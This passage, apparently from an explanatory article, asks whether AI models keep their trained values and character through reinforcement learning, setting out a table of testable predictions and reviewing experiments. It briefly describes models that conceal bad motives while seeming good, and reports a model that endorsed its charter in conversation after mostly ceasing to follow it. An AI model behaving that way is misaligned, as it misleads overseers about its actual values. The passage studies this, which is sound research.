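| Values extend badly to new concepts | Models agree with people on familiar dilemmas but disagree more as situations lose any human precedent | Agreement that stays equally high in unprecedented situations |
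| Traits persist through gradual training | Traits early in RL predict traits at the end | Early measurements that lose their predictive value, even without rewards that oppose the traits |
| Strong RL leaves characters behind | Several measures of human-likeness fall together once RL passes some amount | A slow change, or measures that move in different directions |

Some of these observations would be hard to interpret. A model trained to conceal bad motives could seem to have kept its good traits, which is why the commenter who defended persistence also worried about characters that only pretend to be good. Asking a model about its values will not show whether it has kept them either, since Baines and colleagues' model still endorsed the charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it. Researchers would need to watch what models do when acting on their stated values would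 lower their reward.

Released models provide little evidence on this question, because companies reward character and results in the same training run and change both from one version to the next. OpenAI's midtraining experiment comes closer to a fair test, since its rewards covered only mathematics, programming and reasoning. Most measures of good conduct improved with more RL. But the model was small by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether RL changed how well it predicted what people would do.
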